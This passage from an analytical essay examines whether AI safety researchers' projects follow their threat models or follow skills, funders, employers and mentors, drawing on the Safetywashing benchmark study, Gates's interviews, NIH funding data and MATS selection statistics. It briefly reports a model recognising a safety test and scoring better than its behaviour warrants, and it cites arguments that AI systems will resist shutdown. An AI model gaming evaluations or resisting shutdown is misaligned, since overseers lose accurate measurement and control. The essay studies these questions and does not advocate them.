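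The best reply applies this to the case that prompted the essay. Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the document that describes it. The commenter thought Anthropic would be extremely unlikely to slow down because this document was poor, so if Carlsmith had stayed away, the document would have been worse and dangerous AI would have arrived just as soon. The commenter added that problems often become easier to study as they become legible, because researchers can demonstrate and experiment on them. Wei Dai himself mentions a reply he attributes to Christiano, that solving legible problems can build the knowledge researchers need for less legible ones.

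*Notes on risk compensation* considers a similar effect, in which developers respond to better safety methods by taking more risk. Suppose a technique cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 4%, and the developer then builds a more powerful system that raises it to 7%. The technique has lost half its benefit but is still worth having. It would do harm only if the developer's response pushed the chance above 10%. One commenter thought AI companies and outside safety researchers differ mainly in what they believe about the risks, rather than in how much risk they would accept. If so, showing leaders a danger they have overlooked, as Wei Dai recommends, could change their decisions.

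His argument is sound when leaders would wait for a particular solution, but researchers have to judge this for each problem. Anthropic's recent training delay shows that a company will sometimes wait. But if an unsolved problem would delay a release by only weeks, solving it shortens everyone else's time by only weeks.

Wei Dai's argument also implies that once leaders recognise a problem, researchers working on it should consider moving to one that leaders still overlook, even if their threat models haven't changed. If a researcher who accepts the argument stays without a good reason, habit or her employer probably explains her choice better than her beliefs do.

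### Progress that would have happened anyway

A project can address the right threat and still add little if companies would have made the same progress without it. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) looks for signs of this in the benchmarks researchers use to measure safety.

They first scored 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics, reasoning and medical questions. They put the tests on a common scale and used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores along which the models differed most. This combination accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score:

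capabilities score of a model = its scaled test scores × the weights, added up

Ren and colleagues then ranked the models by capabilities score and by their results on each safety benchmark, arranged so that higher meant safer, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety. For comparison, the ordinary capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. They counted anything below 40% as low.

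| What the benchmark measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knowledge of everyday ethics | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Answering questions used in research on scalable oversight | GPQA | 77.7% |
| Treating groups of people equally | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31.4% |
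| Not simply agreeing with the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −87.5% |

Ren and colleagues found that around half the safety benchmarks they studied largely tracked general capability. A company could improve its results on these benchmarks by training a larger model and then present this as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing. They recommend that anyone who publishes a safety benchmark also report its correlation with general capability. They also found that plausible verbal arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks would have a high correlation.

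A high correlation suggests that the property will improve as companies pursue more capable models, so a safety researcher may contribute more by working on something else, even if the property is important. The negative correlations indicate problems that are likely to get worse without deliberate work. For instance, someone who fears biological attacks has good reason to study how to remove dangerous knowledge from models, because the more capable models in the study had more of it.

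However, the study compares different models, while researchers often want to compare methods on a single model. For example, the Brier score, which measures how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy, can help researchers choose between two ways of improving the same model's confidence estimates. Across different language models, its correlation with accuracy was 95.5%, so there it mostly shows which model answers more questions correctly. Ren and colleagues respond that researchers have tended to abandon rules such as holding the model constant, and that a benchmark should be designed to exclude general ability.

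The later, unplanned growth of hacking skill in Moonshot's Kimi models fits the finding on dangerous knowledge. But a more capable model may also score better on a safety test because it recognises the test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. Its score then improves more than the behaviour people care about. A researcher who saw scores rise with capability might wrongly conclude that capability gains alone were solving the problem.

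Ren and colleagues also conclude that alignment theory is a counterproductive guide to machine-learning research and that empirical measurement should replace it. This goes further than their evidence. They left out interpretability and several other fields that lacked established benchmarks, and correlations among the chat models of 2024 can't show what would happen after the jump that Soares expects. They do accept that speculation can help people identify possible failures. A benchmark can show whether a property is improving, but researchers still need a threat model to judge whether that property would prevent a catastrophe.

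### Work that only buys time

A project that delays dangerous AI by a year without making it safer can still help if other people use the year to look for a solution. If nobody finds one, the catastrophe happens a year later. Suppose researchers have a 10% chance each year of finding a solution. Their chance of finding one is about 27% over three years and 34% over four, so a one-year delay raises it by about 7 percentage points.

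Soares made a similar concession about cooperation between AI companies. He thought it would relieve much of the time pressure, but he didn't expect it to be enough while almost nobody was working on the hard problem. He guessed that, at the previous decade's rate of progress, the theoretical research he favoured would need about a century, so one more year would add very little. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* is just as critical of the field's efforts but treats the alignment of superhuman AI as a solvable machine-learning problem. Someone who agrees with that view has much more reason than Soares to value a delay. Both would say that a delay solves nothing by itself, but they could still disagree about whether campaigning for one is worthwhile.

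## Skills, employers, funders and peers as other explanations

If a researcher would do the same work whatever catastrophe she feared, something other than her threat model led her to it. She may have chosen the work because she trained for it, her employer can use it, funders pay for it, she can publish it, or people she respects favour it. What would get her to change her work depends on which of these reasons applies.

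| Explanation | What should predict her work | What should change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat model | The catastrophe she expects | An argument that changes her mind |
| Skills | Her degree and past projects | Training in a new method |
| Employer | The company's products and models | A new job, or new priorities at the company |
| Funders | The topics that grants cover | A new call for proposals |
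| Publication | What journals and conferences accept | A new venue or an easier kind of result |
| Peers | What the people she respects work on | A respected colleague changing fields |

Several of these explanations usually apply to the same person. A company hires people with the skills its teams need, and the papers they write attract the next recruits. Someone else's threat model can also shape a researcher's work, for example if a funder pays for interpretability because it fears scheming and a student chooses interpretability because funding is available. To separate the explanations, we need cases in which one cause changes and the others stay the same.

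### What 97 AI researchers did after hearing the arguments

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, spoke to 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates had found 92 of them through papers submitted to two large machine-learning conferences, and about three-quarters worked at universities. Gates presented two arguments to them: that highly intelligent systems won't pursue exactly what their designers intended, and that such systems will have an incentive to stop people from shutting them off (Gates, 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). Gates then asked some of them whether they would work on alignment.

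People who expected AGI sooner were more interested in working on alignment. The three who already worked on it all expected AGI within 50 years, and nobody who thought AGI would never arrive wanted to work on alignment. But Gates tended not to ask people about their interest if they dismissed AGI or the arguments, to avoid frustrating them. Of the 21 who said only that AGI would never happen, about five have a recorded answer.

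Accepting the arguments made much less difference. Fifty people have recorded answers on both the first argument and alignment work. Of those who accepted the argument, 32% were interested in alignment work or already doing it, compared with 31% of those who rejected it. Only 13 people rejected it, so a real difference could easily have gone unnoticed.

The researchers themselves cited skills. Gates thinks many of them took the question to be whether they were free to take on an alignment project close to their current research. Nearly all who were potentially interested said they would need to learn more, or would need a more specific research question or some incentive. Those who weren't interested mentioned other priorities, skills and positions. Some may have said this to decline politely. But an earlier survey suggests that people in different jobs do need different things. *Analysis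 of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that academics more often wanted reading lists and project ideas, while people in industry more often wanted jobs, fellowships and credentials that would impress employers.

Five to six months after the interviews, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) reported a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) reported doing something new at work. All 12 had either said no to doing alignment research or had no recorded answer. Of the 13 who had been potentially interested, 11 replied, and none of them had done anything new.

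This is weak evidence that stated interest means little, because the group is very small. If each of the 11 had a 15% chance of acting, there would be about a one-in-six chance that none of them would. A new action could also have been something other than research, such as getting a colleague involved.

Gates concluded that neither timelines nor sympathy with the arguments predicted who would act. People who accepted the argument about designers' intentions were more likely than others to report a new action, but those who accepted the argument about shutdown were less likely.

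One result does favour beliefs. None of the 19 people who said during the interview that they had not changed their mind later reported a new action. If each had a 15% chance of reporting one, this would happen by luck only about 5% of the time. However, Gates made many comparisons without correcting for how many there were, and about one in twenty comparisons between unrelated things will look this unusual. Gates also tended to avoid asking people who seemed unlikely to have changed their minds. One person, who was not blinded, did most of the transcript coding.

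The invitations didn't mention AI safety, but Gates told a reader on LessWrong that a very low response rate had biased the sample towards friendly people. The interviews also tested whether outsiders would take up alignment, which is a different choice from the one a safety researcher makes between threats.

### What it costs to change direction

Researchers in other sciences also rarely move far from what they know. The economist Kyle Myers studied how scientists responded to targeted funding calls from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). He compared the topics of 453 calls from 2006 to 2009 with the applicants' earlier work. His model also allowed for scientists having to guess how many rivals would apply.

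Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018) quotes a draft in which Myers estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation, which he called "a qualitatively small difference", took a fourfold increase in funds, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies a starting point of about $330,000 a year. The abstract of the published version, *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020), gives no figure but also concludes that even a move to marginally different topics takes substantial funding, because switching costs are large.

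A researcher who changes direction because of an argument would also face these obstacles. Suppose she decides another field is more valuable but would need two years to retrain. If she expects ten more useful years, she gets eight in the new field, so a year of the new work has to be worth at least 10/8 = 1.25 times a year of the old. If she expects powerful AI to arrive in three years, she gets only one year in the new field, and that year has to be worth at least three times as much as a year of the old work. Short timelines can therefore keep someone in her old field even after she has adopted a new threat model. A critic who saw only that her work stayed the same might wrongly conclude that her beliefs had no effect on it.

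The NIH figures probably overstate the cost of changing topics in AI safety. A biologist who changes topic may need new equipment, animals and staff, while many safety researchers mainly need a computer and access to a model. Google DeepMind's interpretability team and MIRI both changed direction substantially, although the DeepMind team stayed within interpretability.

### How funders shape a field without changing anyone's mind

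Myers also found that more productive scientists pursue the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than offset the extra cost. So a funder can get more of the work it wants partly by attracting suitable people, without persuading the rest to switch to it.

A funder can also determine which work survives. Arkose, a small non-profit, did much the same outreach as Gates on a larger scale. Between December 2023 and June 2025, its staff held one-to-one calls with 311 machine-learning professionals to explain catastrophic risks from AI and suggest research related to each person's expertise. *Arkose is Closing* reports that 78% of those who gave feedback said the call had sped up their involvement in AI safety. Only 52% gave feedback, so those who said this were about 41% of everyone called, and they responded immediately after the call, before they could have done much.

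Arkose applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and none gave it enough to continue. Its staff chose to close rather than change the project drastically to appeal to funders. If projects often close this way, the researchers who remain will all seem to have beliefs that match what funders support, even if none of them changed a belief or a project to get a grant.

Money matters less to some newcomers than to others. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026), an audit of 17 training programmes, reports that 30% of alumni surveyed by MATS, one of the largest, said they would have taken part without a stipend. These alumni might have entered the field anyway, but many of the others may have been able to take part only because of the stipend.

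### Whether newcomers choose a threat or a mentor

MATS places newcomers (scholars) with established researchers (mentors) for a few months. Its selection process shows how peers, employers and funders can influence someone's first project. MATS picks advisers, who rate potential mentors. The mentors then choose the scholars, who often choose their specific projects. For winter 2024–25, the 12 advisers included people from AI companies' safety teams, non-profits, think tanks and grantmakers. MATS generally accepted mentors the advisers rated at least 7 out of 10, and took some with lower ratings to keep the research diverse.

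| Research track | Mentors who applied | Accepted | Share accepted | Scholars |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 |
| Agency (theories of how agents behave and cooperate) | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 |

Interpretability had the most applicants and the lowest acceptance rate. The share of scholars working on it fell from 44% to 23% in a year. The supply of mentors is a simpler explanation for this drop than a change in the newcomers' fears, though their fears may have changed. MATS said it based a first planned cut, to 35% for summer 2024, on its available mentors and research priorities. A commenter who worked in AI policy argued that scholars' interests were "a function of the program and its selection process". He pointed to ERA, another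 fellowship, which was giving two-thirds of its places to governance. MATS replied that only 7 of the 25 governance and policy researchers it had approached had expressed interest in mentoring.

The advisers may have had good reasons, based on their own threat models, to prefer control to interpretability. If so, threat models did shape the newcomers' work, but mostly through their advisers' choices.

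By summer 2026 MATS had about 100 mentors and 2,203 applicants. Many applicants were open to quite different work. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 3,465 research track selections, or about 1.6 per applicant. In *Neel Nanda stream applications due August 29*, MATS had told applicants to an earlier round to apply to every stream that interested them. This openness is only weak evidence against the influence of threat models, since someone who fears scheming could reasonably apply to work on either interpretability or control.

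Skills clearly affected which research agenda people joined. MATS's *Per-stream-cluster attribute profiles* estimates how each of an applicant's scores related to the odds that a mentor would shortlist them, holding their other scores constant. A maths score one standard deviation higher multiplied the odds by about 3.2 for interpretability, 1.2 for control and 0.9 for dangerous-capability evaluations. These figures are imprecise because interpretability mentors shortlisted only 41 people. The accompanying text also describes the effect for control as strongly negative, although the table shows a small positive one. Still, two applicants with the same fears about AI could easily end up on different agendas because one was better at maths.

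Applicants didn't always get the mentor they wanted, either. According to MATS's *Stream–applicant matching*, 61% of the 108 who accepted a place joined one of their top three streams, including 37% who joined their first choice, while 22% joined a stream they had ranked fourth or lower. Some fellows also have little say over the general direction of their project. In MATS's stream descriptions, one group of mentors advertised in 2026 that it would "assign the project direction", though fellows would have a lot of freedom in how they carried it out.

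In MATS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Megastream*, mentors pitch projects to the fellows, who can also pitch their own. According to the stream's description, the work usually leads to a paper with the fellow as first or joint first author, which gives fellows a good reason to join regardless of their threat model.

Fellows write down a threat model only after they have a mentor. In 2024, MATS asked fellows for a research plan that included a threat model about a month into the programme, according to its *Program Overview*. By then they had been working on their projects for weeks, which gave them a strong reason to find a catastrophe that the work would help prevent.

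Beliefs about threats seem to matter more for getting into MATS. Applicants for summer 2026 ranked AI risks, and MATS scored how closely each ranking matched a reference order. MATS's *Do AI-safety engagement signals predict ranking?* reports that mentors shortlisted 15.1% of applicants in the top fifth of scores and 3.8% of those in the bottom fifth. Mentors may prefer people who share the field's outlook. Another possible explanation is that people who have read a lot about AI safety both know the expected order and make better researchers.

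On this evidence, newcomers to MATS mostly choose among mentors, who select them largely by skill. Newcomers' threat models help explain why they applied to an AI safety programme at all, but explain much less about which projects they end up with.

### When the job changes the belief

Joining a team can also change what someone fears. Kulveit similarly suspected that a summit's guests had echoed its reading list. The commenter on MATS who worked in AI policy thought that people want to work at AI companies because they like the research, and also take up that research because they want to work there. Mentors' ratings offer a little evidence on the second point. In winter 2023–24, mentors rated how strongly each scholar was motivated by reducing risks from AI. About 15% of scholars scored 5 out of 10 or lower, where 5 meant that the scholar might switch focus entirely if the work became too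 inconvenient. Of these, 63% had a mentor at a leading AI company, compared with 27% of the other scholars. MATS thought that company mentors probably both attract more people who want a career at a company and judge scholars more strictly.

These ratings don't show whether anyone's beliefs changed. MATS also found that scholars thought their ability to construct a theory of change had improved by 1.25 points out of 10 during the same programme, but that doesn't show it either. A person could use this skill equally well to choose a project or to justify one she already had.

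### Studies that could separate the causes

The simplest improvement is to record people's threat models before they join a team. MATS has already done this for about 2,200 applicants, but its published analysis compares their rankings of AI risks only with whether mentors shortlisted them. An analyst could check whether, among applicants with similar skills, the risk they ranked first predicts which streams they applied to. The streams they applied to are a better measure than the one they joined, which also depends on mentors' choices. However, MATS (2026) recommends continuing to use the ranking score to screen applicants, and once applicants learn which order scores well, many will give it whether or not they believe it.

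Asking the same people again a year later would show how much the job changed their views. Suppose 40% of all applicants rank scheming first, compared with 60% of those about to join interpretability teams, and a year later 80% of those who joined the teams do. Of the 40-point gap between the teams and the applicants, 20 points appeared after people started work. The other 20 were there before, so the job can't have caused them.

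Some of that later change might have happened anyway, for example because of a frightening incident in the news. A comparison group would help rule this out. None of the 17 programmes in the audit had published such a comparison, although all turn away most applicants and keep the applicants' scores. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* proposes comparing people who barely got in with people who narrowly missed out, since the two groups probably differ little in ability. The audit is about whether the programmes produce more safety researchers, but the same comparison would also show whether they change beliefs.

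In summer 2026 MATS made 126 offers and put 63 more people on a waiting list. Comparing groups of that size would reliably detect a difference in the share of people who hold a belief only if it were about 22 percentage points or more. MATS now runs three fellowships a year, so pooling two years of similar cohorts would lower that threshold to about 9 points. Researchers would need applicants' consent to use their scores and rankings, because applicants supplied them to get a place.

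Funding calls offer another test. Suppose a funder announces grants for AI control research that are open only to academics. Over the next two years, the share of academics' safety papers that are about control rises from 10% to 25%, while the share for similar researchers at non-profits rises from 10% to 15%. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, the call accounts for about 10 of the 15 percentage points in the academics' increase. If the researchers had also stated their threat models before and after the call, we could see whether their beliefs stayed the same while their work changed, or whether they became more worried about scheming after getting a grant to study it.

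At the NIH, panels of specialists in one area of science review applications together, but the applications then compete for money within separate institutes, such as the National Cancer Institute. Myers used these groupings to construct his comparisons. A safety funder could similarly have one panel rate all proposals and then fund them from separate budgets for, say, misuse and misalignment. Some proposals would then get money while others with the same rating wouldn't, depending on how much money was left in each budget.

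MATS added a biosecurity track for autumn 2026, which may allow a small test of whether applicants' fears come before their choice of mentor. If MATS kept its question about ranking risks, people who applied in both summer and autumn answered it before and after the track existed. Someone who ranked biological attacks first both times and moved to the new track probably had the fear first and lacked only a mentor. If an applicant ranked them first only when applying to the new track, she may have chosen the mentor first.
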